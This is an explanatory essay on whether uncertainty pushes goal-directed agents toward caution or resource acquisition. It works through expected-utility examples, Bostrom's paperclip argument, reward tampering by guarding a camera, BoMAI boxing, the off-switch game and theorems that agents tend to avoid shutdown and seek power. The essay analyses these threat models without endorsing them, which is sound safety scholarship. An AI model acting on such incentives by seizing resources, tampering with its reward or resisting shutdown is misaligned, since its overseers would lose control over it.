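# Does uncertainty make goal-directed agents cautious or acquisitive?

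## What do "uncertain", "cautious" and "acquisitive" mean here?

Decision theory, economics and reinforcement learning all study how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science in which a program improves its behaviour by collecting rewards. Work in all three fields bears on whether uncertainty makes an agent with a goal hold back or gather more resources to be on the safe side, and there are credible formal arguments for each answer.

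Uncertainty can make a machine acquisitive. Suppose a machine has to fill a tank and the gauge reads full. Gauges can stick, so there is a small chance that the tank is still short. Another bucket makes success slightly more likely, so the machine adds one, and then perhaps fetches a second gauge and a spare pump. Uncertainty can also make a machine cautious. For example, a machine that has to drain a pipe comes to an unlabeled valve and has no information about what it does, so it stops and calls the operator.

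These cases are consistent with each other because the machines are unsure of different things, can take different actions, and may follow different rules for choosing. The same differences explain much of the apparent conflict between the formal results.

### Agents, utilities and averages

An agent is anything that chooses acts based on what it expects them to bring about and how much it values those results. Households, firms and robots can all be agents. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, similarly describes artificial agents as systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. An agent's utility function gives each outcome a numerical score for how good the agent considers it.

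Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, tells the agent to pick the act with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o of the act A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of choosing whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying it has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home means either getting wet (0) or walking dry with free hands (10), so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and carrying the umbrella is the better choice. The entry then changes the utilities to 4 for carrying, 2 for wet and 8 for free hands. This keeps the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4 against 4, so it becomes the better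 choice. Two walkers with the same forecast and the same ranking of outcomes can therefore differ in how careful they look, purely because the gaps between their utilities differ.

The probabilities here are usually degrees of belief, and evidence changes them. Suppose the pipe-draining machine assigns a probability of 0.5 to the valve opening onto a drain and 0.5 to it opening onto a steam line. It touches the pipe and finds it warm. One in ten drains is warm, compared with nine in ten steam lines. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance that such a pipe would be warm, giving 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the drain and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the steam line. Rescaling these results to add up to 1 gives 0.9 for the steam line, which is the probability the machine should now assign to it.

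Many agents make a long run of choices, and then the thing to evaluate is a policy, a rule that maps everything the agent has seen so far to its next act. In reinforcement learning each step brings a reward r, and the value of a policy is the expected sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes ten steps late counts for about 0.35. With γ at 0.99 it counts for about 0.90. A patient agent therefore has more reason to spend its early steps on tools and fuel that pay off later, and it has that reason even if it is certain of everything.

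### Four kinds of uncertainty

*Uncertainty about success* means not knowing whether the goal has been met. The tank-filler has this problem. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) gives the best-known version, in which an enchanted broom is 99.9% sure its cauldron is full and still looks for ways to become more certain.

*Model uncertainty* is not knowing which description of the world is true, which differs from knowing the odds of a chance event. The standard illustration is Daniel Ellsberg's urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black and yellow in unknown proportion. Offered a $100 prize, most people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences for someone who only wants the best chance of the prize, because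 the first implies that the probability of black is below one third and the second implies that it is above one third. People seem to prefer bets whose odds they know. Writers in the field use risk, uncertainty, ignorance and ambiguity for different grades of not knowing, but the philosophical text *Decision Theory* points out that they draw the lines in different places.

*Goal uncertainty* means that an agent does not know what it should want. For example, a robot might be told to clear a yard that contains a stack of old timber. Burning the timber is worth +10 if the owner considers it rubbish and −6 if the owner wants it, and the robot thinks these are equally likely. Burning is worth +2 on average and leaving the stack alone is worth 0, so the robot burns it, just as it would if it were certain that burning was worth +2. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues,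 2016) notes that, in general, an agent with no way of learning more about its reward can act on the average of the possible rewards and lose nothing. Goal uncertainty therefore does not by itself make an agent hesitate.

*An observer's ignorance* is uncertainty about what the agent wants, held by someone other than the agent. For example, when a van comes to a fork with one village down the left road and three down the right, a bystander who knows nothing of the van's business should give odds of three to one that it turns right. The driver, meanwhile, knows the address and is not keeping any options open. A driver who had lost the address might pull over and ring the office, or might take the right-hand road to keep three villages within reach. We can't tell from the bystander's odds which of these the driver would do.

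Several of the best-known results on resource-seeking concern a bystander's uncertainty about what an agent wants. They are about instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals (things wanted for themselves) have reasons to pursue the same instrumental goals (things wanted because they help), such as resources. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) introduces its probability distribution over reward functions with the remark that "we may be unsure which reward function an agent will optimize". It adds that its theorems do not depend on anyone being unsure, since they hold even for a distribution that puts all its weight on one reward function. Tarsney draws utility functions at random to represent ignorance about an agent's final goals, while the agent itself maximises whichever function it has. In *Instrumental Divergence*,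 J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent named Sia, who is certain of its own desires, and says that the probabilities are "our probability distribution over Sia's desires".

Compare *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), which ties the pursuit of disempowering sub-goals to moral certainty and conjectures that agents unsure of the right thing to do are much more likely to tolerate the agency of others. Beside a theorem that most reward functions favour keeping options open, this looks like a flat contradiction: not knowing the goal leads to power-seeking, and not knowing the goal leads to tolerance. But the ignorance belongs to different parties. An observer can be wholly in the dark about an agent that is certain of its goal, and can know for a fact that some other agent is unsure of its own. The theorem and the conjecture could both be true. (The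 conjecture may also be false. It needs an argument of its own, and the yard robot is a warning that doubt about the goal can leave behaviour exactly as it was.)

### What the agent does about it

"Cautious" and "acquisitive" each cover several kinds of behaviour, and a result about one kind often says nothing about the rest.

An agent is acquisitive if it holds more resources, options or control than the task seems to need, such as spare pumps, money or control over the water supply. Extra effort alone isn't acquisitive, since a machine can check its gauge all night without acquiring anything. An agent is cautious if it avoids novel or irreversible actions, waits, stops and gives up the task, or defers the choice to someone else. None of these cautious behaviours is always safe. A pump that halts with a valve half open can flood the room, and the person an agent defers to may choose something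 reckless.

Acquisitiveness also requires more than resources being useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often conflate: that something would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Money would help Thorstad with many aims, but Thorstad still wouldn't rob a bank, because other things matter too. In a related example from Gallow, Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, so hoarding resources on the way would only delay her. Proving that resources are useful to nearly everyone therefore doesn't show how much any particular agent will collect.

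An agent can be both cautious and acquisitive. A household that does not know how hard the winter will be might store twice its usual fuel. It gathers more than it will probably burn because it could not recover from running out. Economists distinguish two tendencies that are easy to confuse in such a household: risk aversion, a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average, and prudence, which leads people to save more when their future income is uncertain. An agent can also be neither cautious nor acquisitive, like a climber who leaves the spare rope at home to travel light. Evidence that uncertainty makes an agent cautious therefore does not show that it will want less.

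### Three rules for choosing

Expected utility is only one way to turn beliefs into a choice. Let m be a description of the world that the agent has not ruled out, w(m) the probability the agent gives m, and EUₘ(A) the expected utility of act A if m is true.

The best-average rule weighs every description by its probability and picks the act with the largest Σ w(m) × EUₘ(A).

The worst-case rule looks only at the least favourable description and picks the act with the largest minimum over m of EUₘ(A).

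The best-case rule looks only at the most favourable description and picks the act with the largest maximum over m of EUₘ(A).

Bradley introduces a cruder form of these rules in *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, using a bet that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads and costs $5 if it lands tails. Someone who assumes the worst refuses, since tails loses money. Someone who assumes the best accepts. The average payoff is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = $2.50, so someone who goes by the average also accepts. Bradley calls the first two strategies flawed because they ignore the probabilities, which they do when applied to single outcomes like this.

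The three rules are less crude when applied to whole descriptions of the world. If the agent knows that the coin is fair, it has only one description to consider, worth $2.50, and all three rules accept the bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), notes that decision rules of this family all agree with expected utility when there is only one set of probabilities. If the coin is instead bent so that it lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and the agent thinks these equally likely, the bet is worth −$2 on the unfavourable description and $7 on the favourable one. The average is still $2.50. If dollars stand in for utility, the best-average and best-case rules still accept the bet, but the worst-case rule refuses it.

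How pessimistic a worst-case agent is depends on which world-models it considers. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define a learner that ranks its world-models by probability, keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a set threshold, and plans for the worst of those. With a 95% threshold, an agent that is 97% sure the coin favours heads would drop the unfavourable model and take the bet. An agent that instead plans for the best of the models it keeps is an optimist. Cohen and Hutter say optimism is meant to encourage exploration and pessimism to discourage novelty.

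An agent's rule for handling uncertainty can matter more than how uncertain it is. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same past data, which covered only one of two levers. That lever gave a reward half the time. An agent that penalized the unknown lever heavily enough never tried it. An agent that averaged over the possibilities tried the unknown lever briefly and then settled on whichever lever was better. It did slightly worse than the first agent when the unknown lever was the poorer one, and clearly better otherwise.

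### Adding uncertainty and nothing else

A fair test of whether uncertainty makes an agent cautious or acquisitive holds its goal and options fixed, adds uncertainty, and looks at how its chosen act changes. If the pipe-draining machine learns that the valve might release steam, it may well leave the valve alone, but the risk of steam makes opening the valve worse on average as well as less certain. To separate these effects, economists use a mean-preserving spread, which spreads the possible results more widely without changing their average. Bending the coin did this to the bet's expected value. The average stayed at $2.50, and only the worst-case agent changed its choice.

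An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent to a wider spread in utility as such. Uncertainty affects its choices only in other ways, for example when the utility of money flattens out as the amounts grow, or when a further act can raise the chance of success. Another bucket of water is useless to a machine that is certain its tank is full, but if the machine is only 99.9% sure, the bucket could raise its chance of success by up to 0.1 percentage points.

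The robot may also be able to ask the timber's owner, who is at the yard gate, willing to answer and always right. Asking first is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and lighting the fire without asking is worth 2, so the robot asks. If burning is instead equally likely to be worth +20 or −16, its average value is still 2, but asking is worth 10. A robot certain that burning is worth 2 gains nothing by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this comparison for a robot that can act, defer to a person or switch itself off. They show that if the person chooses rationally, the robot's incentive to defer grows as it becomes more uncertain about the value of acting, with the average value held fixed.

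An observer's ignorance cannot be part of the comparison in this way, because it doesn't affect what the agent does. If the bystander at the fork knew nothing about the van, the bystander's odds would change, but the van would still take the same road.

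## Does an agent that can never be sure it has finished keep working for ever?

The tank-filler with the unreliable gauge keeps fetching buckets even though its goal is to fill only one tank. The best-known argument that such an agent might keep working comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A machine told to make as many paperclips as possible might turn the whole Earth into paperclips, so its owner might ask for exactly one million instead. Bostrom replies that this would not limit the machine's work, because it can never give zero probability to having false memories or having hallucinated the whole batch. Continuing may therefore always have a slightly higher expected utility than stopping.

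In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2018) summarises Bostrom's argument that the machine's next step depends on how its goal is worded. If the goal is at least a million paperclips, the machine makes spares in case some are missing. If the goal is exactly a million, spares would spoil it, so the machine builds more and more computing power to check its count, and that too could use up everything. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example with only ten paperclips and uses Bostrom's name for the result, "infrastructure profusion".

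The argument surprises people because the goal looks modest. Soares points out that the enchanted broom's score has a ceiling, whereas a point for every bucket would obviously tempt it to overfill the cauldron. But the broom maximises its *expected* score, which stays below the ceiling as long as there is any doubt that the cauldron is full. The cauldron might have a leak, for example, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

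An agent can also doubt whether it will ever succeed. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) retells the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's example of a machine that has to prove a mathematical conjecture. More computing power makes a proof more likely, so the machine turns the planet into computers. Anything people keep for their own use lowers its chance of success.

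Bayes' rule supports the claim that the doubt never quite disappears. If a machine starts with odds of 9 to 1 that it has succeeded, and then sees evidence that is a thousand times more likely if it has succeeded than if it has failed, its odds rise to 9,000 to 1. Only evidence that would be impossible if it had failed could make it certain, and a machine that allows for the possibility that it is hallucinating never gets such evidence.

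### The stopping point

So the probability of success stays below 1, but whether the agent keeps working depends on how much the next bit of effort would raise that probability and what the agent would give up by making that effort.

Let the goal be worth 1 if the agent achieves it and 0 otherwise. Let x be the resources the agent puts in, p(x) the resulting probability of success, and c the cost of one more unit, as a fraction of the goal's value. Then

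EU(x) = p(x) − c × x

If each unit helps less than the one before, the agent stops at p′(x) = c, where the next unit adds only as much probability as it costs. If c is zero and p(x) keeps rising, however slowly, the agent has no stopping point. Both writers include the zero-cost condition. Soares's broom has "extra resources lying around", and Bostrom's earlier paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) says that an agent wanting 32 paperclips could pursue unlimited resources if doing so had no relevant cost.

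Suppose an agent has made its paperclips and thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the batch falls short. Each check catches half of the remaining possible shortfalls, and the agent then fixes them, so the chance of a shortfall halves. Without the repairs, checking would be worthless to an agent that cares about paperclips and not about its own confidence. After n checks the chance of a shortfall is 0.1/2ⁿ, and the nth check has added the same amount to the probability of success. If each check uses up one millionth of the goal's value, the 16th is worth making, since it adds about 1.5 millionths. The 17th would add only about 0.8 of a millionth, so the agent stops at 16. Reducing that loss a million times, to a million-millionth per check, leads the agent to make 36 checks, only 20 more.

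The result is very different if the doubt shrinks more slowly, say as 0.1/(1 + x).

| Cost of one unit, as a share of the goal's value | Checks, if each halves the doubt | Units, if doubt falls as 0.1/(1 + x) |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 6 | 9 |
| One millionth | 16 | about 315 |
| One million-millionth | 36 | about 316,000 |
| Nothing | no limit | no limit |

The two patterns are closely related. If each check halves the doubt but needs twice as much equipment as the one before (1 unit, then 2, then 4), the agent has used x = 2ⁿ − 1 units after n checks. Its doubt is then 0.1/2ⁿ, or 0.1/(1 + x). An agent with very low costs therefore stops after a few dozen units if the last faults are as easy to find as the first, but takes hundreds of thousands if faults get steadily harder to find.

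The size of the original doubt matters much less. At a penalty of one millionth, doubling the doubt from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the number of checks from 16 to 17 in the first pattern, and the number of units from about 315 to 446 in the second. An agent with no doubt makes no checks if they carry any penalty. If they carry none, it is indifferent between checking and stopping, so it might keep checking even though it is certain.

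### Guarding a reward for ever

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne extended the argument to a goal that lasts indefinitely in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Cohen and Hutter summarise it for general readers in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A reinforcement learner sees the box through a camera and receives the number as its reward. It can't tell from its past rewards whether the reward follows the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera. It can test this by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the paper, so from then on the agent tries to control what the camera sees, and the state of the world matters to it only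 as a means to that.

As in the story of the broom, the agent can always use more energy to protect the camera against asteroids, cosmic rays or interfering people. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen says that such an agent will always use more energy to build "an ever-more-secure fortress" for its sensors. It would use extraordinary amounts of energy to rule out a comet strike.

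This agent has more at stake than the paperclip maker, because it could lose its reward at every future step. Suppose the camera yields a reward of 1 per step and has a chance h of breaking after each one. With discount factor γ, its future is worth

1 / (1 − γ(1 − h))

If h is one in a thousand and γ is 0.99, the value is about 91. Halving the risk of breakage raises it to about 95. For a more patient agent, with γ at 0.9999, halving the risk raises the value from about 909 to about 1,667. An agent with γ at 0 cares only about the current step and gains nothing from lowering the risk.

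Further assumptions are needed to conclude that this would lead to catastrophe. The Conversation article assumes that an agent could gain enough power to take all the usable energy, and that sufficiently advanced agents would beat humans in direct competition. According to Cohen's follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, the paper makes six assumptions. Cohen applies the argument to agents that plan over the long term and can take over the world, and does not expect merely human-level AI to be such a threat, except by helping to create something more advanced.

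Some critics doubt that a trained agent would be trying to get reward, since an agent trained on chess might just be trying to win at chess. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another and plays each of them fifty times. To do well, it has to work out what produces reward and then do that, and an agent that has learned this strategy would find that it works elsewhere too. This is a good reply for agents that must learn new tasks as they go. It is weaker for specialised agents, because Cohen grants that an agent could get very high rewards at chess just by trying to win.

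### Costs, and other things to want

People with finite goals seldom act like the broom, because checking takes time they want for other things. Someone who has locked the front door may go back once to try the handle, but going back ten times would take up the evening. An agent with a single finite goal has no other use for its time or materials once it has apparently succeeded, so its cost c could be close to zero. Having several finite goals may not prevent endless checking. An agent that wants three genuine paintings, and believes it has them, could still put all its spare resources into looking for signs of forgery.

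A goal that rewards speed, like that of Gallow's milk-fetching Sia, penalises delay only until the delivery is made. Suppose a delivery is worth 1 minus 0.01 for every minute it takes, and a failed delivery is worth 0. After ten minutes Sia is 99.9% sure that the milk has arrived. If it hasn't, a check would let her deliver another quart by minute 30, for a value of 0.7. The check therefore has an expected value of 0.001 × 0.7 = 0.0007. Sia has nothing else to do, so even this small gain gives her a reason to check.

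The designers could build a penalty for energy use into the goal, or they could set a fixed limit. Commenters on *Superintelligence 12* suggest limits on energy, on computing time and on the area in which the machine may act. One of them would include all the energy spent under the machine's control, but admits to not knowing how. This is a serious gap, because a machine penalized only for its own electricity use can get somebody else to do the counting. Another commenter notes that Bostrom considers similar limits at length and concludes that constraining the machine would still be extremely difficult. A limit can also bring back the original problem, because if staying under it is part of the goal, the machine can be unsure whether it has done so and may try to get more equipment to find out.

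A very powerful agent's costs may be tiny, but the table shows that this undermines an argument from costs only if the remaining faults get harder to find. If they stay easy to find, even an agent with costs of a million-millionth stops after 36 checks, which is no cause for concern. If each halving of the doubt takes twice the equipment, an agent with tiny costs will take a huge amount. Bostrom and Soares argue that the benefit of further effort never reaches zero, and Bostrom adds in *The Superintelligent Will* that repeated tests would bring steeply diminishing returns. Returns diminish steeply in both columns of the table, though, and for any agent with some costs the amount it takes depends on whether each halving of the doubt needs more equipment than the last.

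### Doubts that no effort can reduce

An agent acts on a doubt only if acting would reduce it. Suppose the paperclip maker starts with a doubt of 0.1, of which 0.09 comes from careless counting and 0.01 from a possible fault in its only counting machine. Each recount halves the first part and leaves the second unchanged. If each check lowers its utility by one millionth, the agent still makes 16 checks, then stops with a doubt of slightly over 0.01. That is thousands of times the doubt it would have had if it were sure the machine worked, but the agent makes no extra recounts because they wouldn't reduce the remaining doubt enough.

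An agent that can't be sure it has finished might acquire a second counting machine to check its work. Recounting with the first machine takes only effort, but once the agent has learned all it can from that machine, it may start looking for more equipment. How much more it seeks depends on whether the new equipment could fail in the same way as the old.

Bostrom's example of hallucination is an extreme case of a doubt that extra work can do little to resolve. If the machine has hallucinated the million paperclips, it may well hallucinate the recount, the second counting machine and the extra paperclips too. Extra work would help only if the hallucination were partial or had already ended. An agent that loses nothing by working will still act on that slim chance. If work carries even a small penalty, the wilder doubts may be the first to stop affecting what the agent does, because they are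 the hardest to do anything about.

### Deadlines and episodes

Further work is pointless once a deadline has passed. If the goal is to deliver a quart of milk in the next ten minutes, no checking after that can change whether the milk arrived in time. *Superintelligence 12* likewise lists short time horizons among the features that should make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable.

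The deadline doesn't discourage the agent from acquiring things before time runs out. During those ten minutes, it has a reason to take anything that makes delivery more likely, such as a second van or control of the traffic lights. Ten minutes may be too short to take much, but a fast enough agent might take a great deal, as could an agent with a deadline at the end of the century. The agent may also doubt its clock. If it thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the deadline hasn't passed, and there is no penalty for acting, it still has a reason to carry on. Deadlines therefore work best when combined with a penalty for acting, which can be very small.

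Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, combine a time limit with a physical barrier in a design called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI works in episodes and maximises only the reward for the current one. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. By the time its actions can affect the outside world, it has already received all the reward it was maximising, so power over the outside world is useless to it.

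The sealed room is essential, because an agent that cares only about the next hour but can reach the internet might use that hour to take control of whatever issues its reward. Cohen and colleagues prove only that BoMAI eventually learns that changing the outside world won't affect its reward, and the proof needs a further assumption, which they test empirically. They also say that the design needs far too much computation to run as it stands, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives.

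BoMAI also differs from the broom in how it handles unlikely possibilities. At the start of each episode it picks a most probable model of the world and plans by that model alone. Suppose it gives a one-in-a-million probability to a model on which the outside world does affect its reward. The broom would act on a chance that small if acting had no downside, but BoMAI ignores it when it is planning for itself. Part of BoMAI's indifference to the outside world may therefore come from this way of planning rather than from the short episodes or the room.

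### When taking more could backfire

Soares and Bostrom treat extra resources as always helping a little. But taking them may provoke resistance, in which case p(x) can fall as x grows. Uncertainty about how people will react can then make the agent stop, even if it has no reason to save effort. Suppose the agent wants a million paperclips to exist, and thinks there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that seizing a steelworks would lead people to destroy the ones it has made. Once it thinks the chance that it has miscounted is below about one in ten thousand, seizing the steelworks would do more harm than good, because the most it could gain is the removal of that doubt.

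How much the risk of resistance restrains an agent depends on its exact goal. If the goal is to *have made* a million paperclips, nobody can undo that once it has happened, so an agent that has already succeeded has nothing to lose from resistance. The restraint also depends on the agent's strength, since an agent that expects to win any fight will see little risk in starting one.

An agent has more to lose if its goal repeats, for example if it must make exactly ten million paperclips every year. After thousands of recounts, the chance of an error in this year's total is tiny. Taking over the planet to recount once more might start a war or cause a natural disaster that stops production next year. Either is surely more likely than an error in the count, so the agent should not take over the planet.

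That is a sound argument against taking over the planet in order to *recount*. But the agent could also use the planet to protect next year's production, which would put it in the same position as the agent with the camera. In the earlier figures, with years as the steps, production has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending for good each year. Seizing resources would halve that chance but might provoke a war that ends production immediately. With γ at 0.99, seizing them is worthwhile if the agent puts the risk of such a war below about 4.5%, and with γ at 0.9999, if it puts the risk below about 45%. An agent that cares about the distant future has more to lose from a war and more to gain from security, and in this example greater patience makes it much more willing to risk war.

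### Would the machine trust its own helper?

Gans models how an AI gains power in a "jungle economy", where any agent can take everything from anyone weaker. Each person has a strength between 0 and 1 and holds some resources. The AI starts with no strength and has to spend resources to gain it. It keeps gaining strength as long as the next person's resources are worth more than those it must spend to become strong enough to take them.

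Suppose, for example, that the resources are spread evenly and add up to 1, and that reaching strength s uses up s². The AI stops at strength 0.5, where the next person's resources are worth exactly what it would use up to get them. By then it has taken 0.5 and used up 0.25. If reaching strength s uses up only 0.4s², each further person's resources are worth taking, and the AI takes everything. The stopping rule is the same as before, but here the AI is uncertain about nothing and simply gains from having more.

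Gans then changes one assumption, so that an AI can improve itself only by switching on another, specialised AI. A paperclip maker that wants power now has to create a power-gathering AI. It faces the same control problem with this new AI that people face with AI, because the new AI would be stronger than its maker and could take all its maker's resources, leaving no paperclips. The paperclip maker foresees this and never switches the new AI on.

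The paperclip maker might try giving its helper the limited goal of gathering enough power, handing over the resources and then switching off. Gans uses a version of Bostrom's argument to reply that the helper would stay on and keep gathering power, because switching off is irreversible and it can't be certain that it has enough power or that its maker will never need it again. In this case, the helper's doubt about having finished discourages acquisition, because it makes the helper too dangerous for the paperclip maker to create.

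This argument is ingenious, but it depends heavily on the assumption about specialised AIs. Gans says that the danger returns if a single AI can grow more powerful while keeping its original goal, and leaves open whether one could. An AI that could buy more computers and run the same program on them would seem to need no independent helper.

### Acquisition without any doubt

Many of the most alarming examples of acquisitive machines don't involve uncertainty. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has a use for every extra ton of steel, even if it knows exactly how many paperclips it has and what the steel will produce. Uncertainty about whether it would win a fight for the steel could even restrain an agent like this.

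Soares notes that a system with a limited overall task may also contain parts that each have an open-ended aim of their own, such as maximising how efficiently the system uses its memory. Such a part could keep requiring resources after the system has confirmed that the task is finished.

We can tell the cases apart by considering what each agent would do if it had no doubts and everything else stayed the same. If checking has any downside at all, the agent that wants one million paperclips stops as soon as it is certain it has them. The agent guarding its camera stops building walls once it is certain that nothing can ever harm the camera. The agent that wants as many paperclips as possible keeps mining even when it has no doubts.

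## Does not knowing the goal favour gathering resources and options?

The tank-filler and the paperclip maker know their goals and doubt only whether they have achieved them. An agent can also be unsure of the goal itself. The earlier example of the van at the fork, with one village down the left road and three down the right, can show what difference that makes. The driver can visit only one village. Each village's value to the driver is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and is independent of the other villages' values.

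A driver who knows all four values goes to the best village. Each of the four is equally likely to be the best, so a bystander who knows none of the values should expect the van to turn right 75% of the time.

Now suppose the driver doesn't know the values either, but the office will phone with the values when the van reaches the end of the road it takes. The left road is worth 0.5 on average. The right road lets the driver pick the best of three villages, and the highest of three such values averages 0.75. The driver therefore turns right, and would pay a toll of up to 0.25 to do so.

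If the office will never ring, every village is worth 0.5 given what the driver knows, and so is each road. The driver is therefore indifferent between the roads, and will go left if there is even a tiny toll on the right-hand road.

So a driver who doesn't know the goal will give up value for options only because they might learn the goal in time to use them. If the chance of that is q, the right road is worth 0.5 + 0.25q, so a driver who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of a call will give up at most 0.025 for the options. A driver who is certain that every village is worth exactly 0.5 will give up nothing. The average value is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from uncertainty, which does make the agent acquisitive here.

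The bystander's 75% and the driver's 0.75 match only because the villages' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the values are instead spread evenly from 0.9 to 1, the bystander's odds stay at 75%, but the highest toll the waiting driver will pay falls to 0.025. That toll depends on how much an uninformed driver expects to gain by turning right, while the odds measure only how often an informed driver prefers that road. With the original values, raising the toll from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the share of informed drivers who turn right from about 55% to about 45%, but a driver waiting for the call goes from always turning right to never doing so.

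### Paying for a longer menu

The economist David Kreps gave a general account of the waiting driver's behaviour in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). In his model, a person chooses a menu now and a dish from it later. Kreps assumes the person can rank all possible menus consistently, and adds two conditions. The first is that a longer menu is never worse than a shorter one it contains. The second is that if adding certain dishes doesn't improve a menu, adding them still doesn't improve it after other dishes have been added.

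Kreps proved that anyone who meets these conditions ranks menus as if by the formula

V(M) = Σₛ max U(d, s)

where s runs over the tastes the person might turn out to have, and the maximum picks the best dish d on the menu M for each taste. U includes the weight the person gives to each taste. Suppose you are equally likely to want fish tonight (fish 10, stew 4) or stew (fish 2, stew 8). A menu with only fish is worth 6 on average, and so is a menu with only stew. A menu with both is worth 9, because you will know your taste by the time you order.

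Here the agent itself is uncertain, and it expects the uncertainty to end before it makes the final choice. Kreps's theorem infers the agent's possible tastes from how it ranks menus, but this ranking doesn't determine how likely the agent thinks each taste is. Doubling a taste's probability and halving its utilities would leave the ranking unchanged.

Many sensible people break the first condition. A dieter, for example, may prefer a menu without cake. Gallow points out that a longer menu also takes longer to think about, and that having more options than your neighbours can make them resent you.

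Kreps's result also bears on what an agent gathers, as well as how much. Money is a menu of everything it can buy, so someone unsure of next year's tastes has a reason to hold money instead of buying a boat. That changes the form of the person's wealth and may leave the amount the same. The driver gives up something too, since a toll paid for options is no longer there to spend on anything else. (Firms have a similar reason to delay an investment they cannot undo.)

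### POWER

Turner and colleagues made the value of options part of a theory of power-seeking. Their agents move between a finite number of states, such as positions in a maze, and a reward function gives a number to each state. They define the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward an agent can collect starting from s, and E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent gets whatever it does next. The fraction in front converts a total over all future steps into an average per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two others has a POWER of 2/3, and one with three places to settle has 3/4, the same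 as the right road.

The formula finds the best policy for each reward function separately, then averages their values. POWER therefore measures a state's value to an agent that will know its reward function by the time it has to act, like the driver waiting for the call. Averaging the rewards first and then finding the best policy would describe the driver who never gets a call, for whom both roads are worth 1/2.

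The agents in the theorems, though, already know their reward functions and follow them perfectly, so any uncertainty about the goal is the observer's.

The central argument relies on counting possible goals. Rewards of 10, 5, 3 and 0 can be assigned to the four villages in 24 ways. The 10 goes to the left-hand village in 6 of them and to a right-hand village in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove a general version, which applies when the futures open to the agent after one act include a relabelled copy of those open after another, and the agent can't reach either set by some other route. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the act with more futures as favour the other act.

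Exact copies are hard to find. If all three right-hand villages are further from the fork than the left-hand one, none of them can stand in for it exactly, because an impatient driver cares about the extra distance. The condition is easier to meet for an agent that cares only about its average reward in the very long run, because only the places where it could end up matter. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, and there are usually many other places to end up, so avoiding shutdown earns more reward under most rearrangements. In the video game Pac-Man, avoiding the ghosts earns more under most rearrangements, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring.

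An act can lead to more POWER and still be wrong for most reward functions, because POWER averages value over reward functions, while the theorem counts how many of them favour the act. Suppose the left-hand village is worth 0.2, and each of the three right-hand villages has an independent one-in-ten chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worthless. The chance that at least one is worth 1 is 27%, so the driver waiting for the call values the right road at 0.27 and takes it. A driver who already knew the villages' values would take it only 27% of the time.

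Keeping options open can also look like caution. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Under most reward functions, the robot has a reason not to break the vase straight away, because that would rule out every future with an unbroken vase. The same preference for options makes an agent careful with what is already there and eager for anything that would add to its options. On how much such an agent would gather, they only conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they say that they don't yet formally understand when POWER-seeking disempowers others.

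### Agents that are far from perfect

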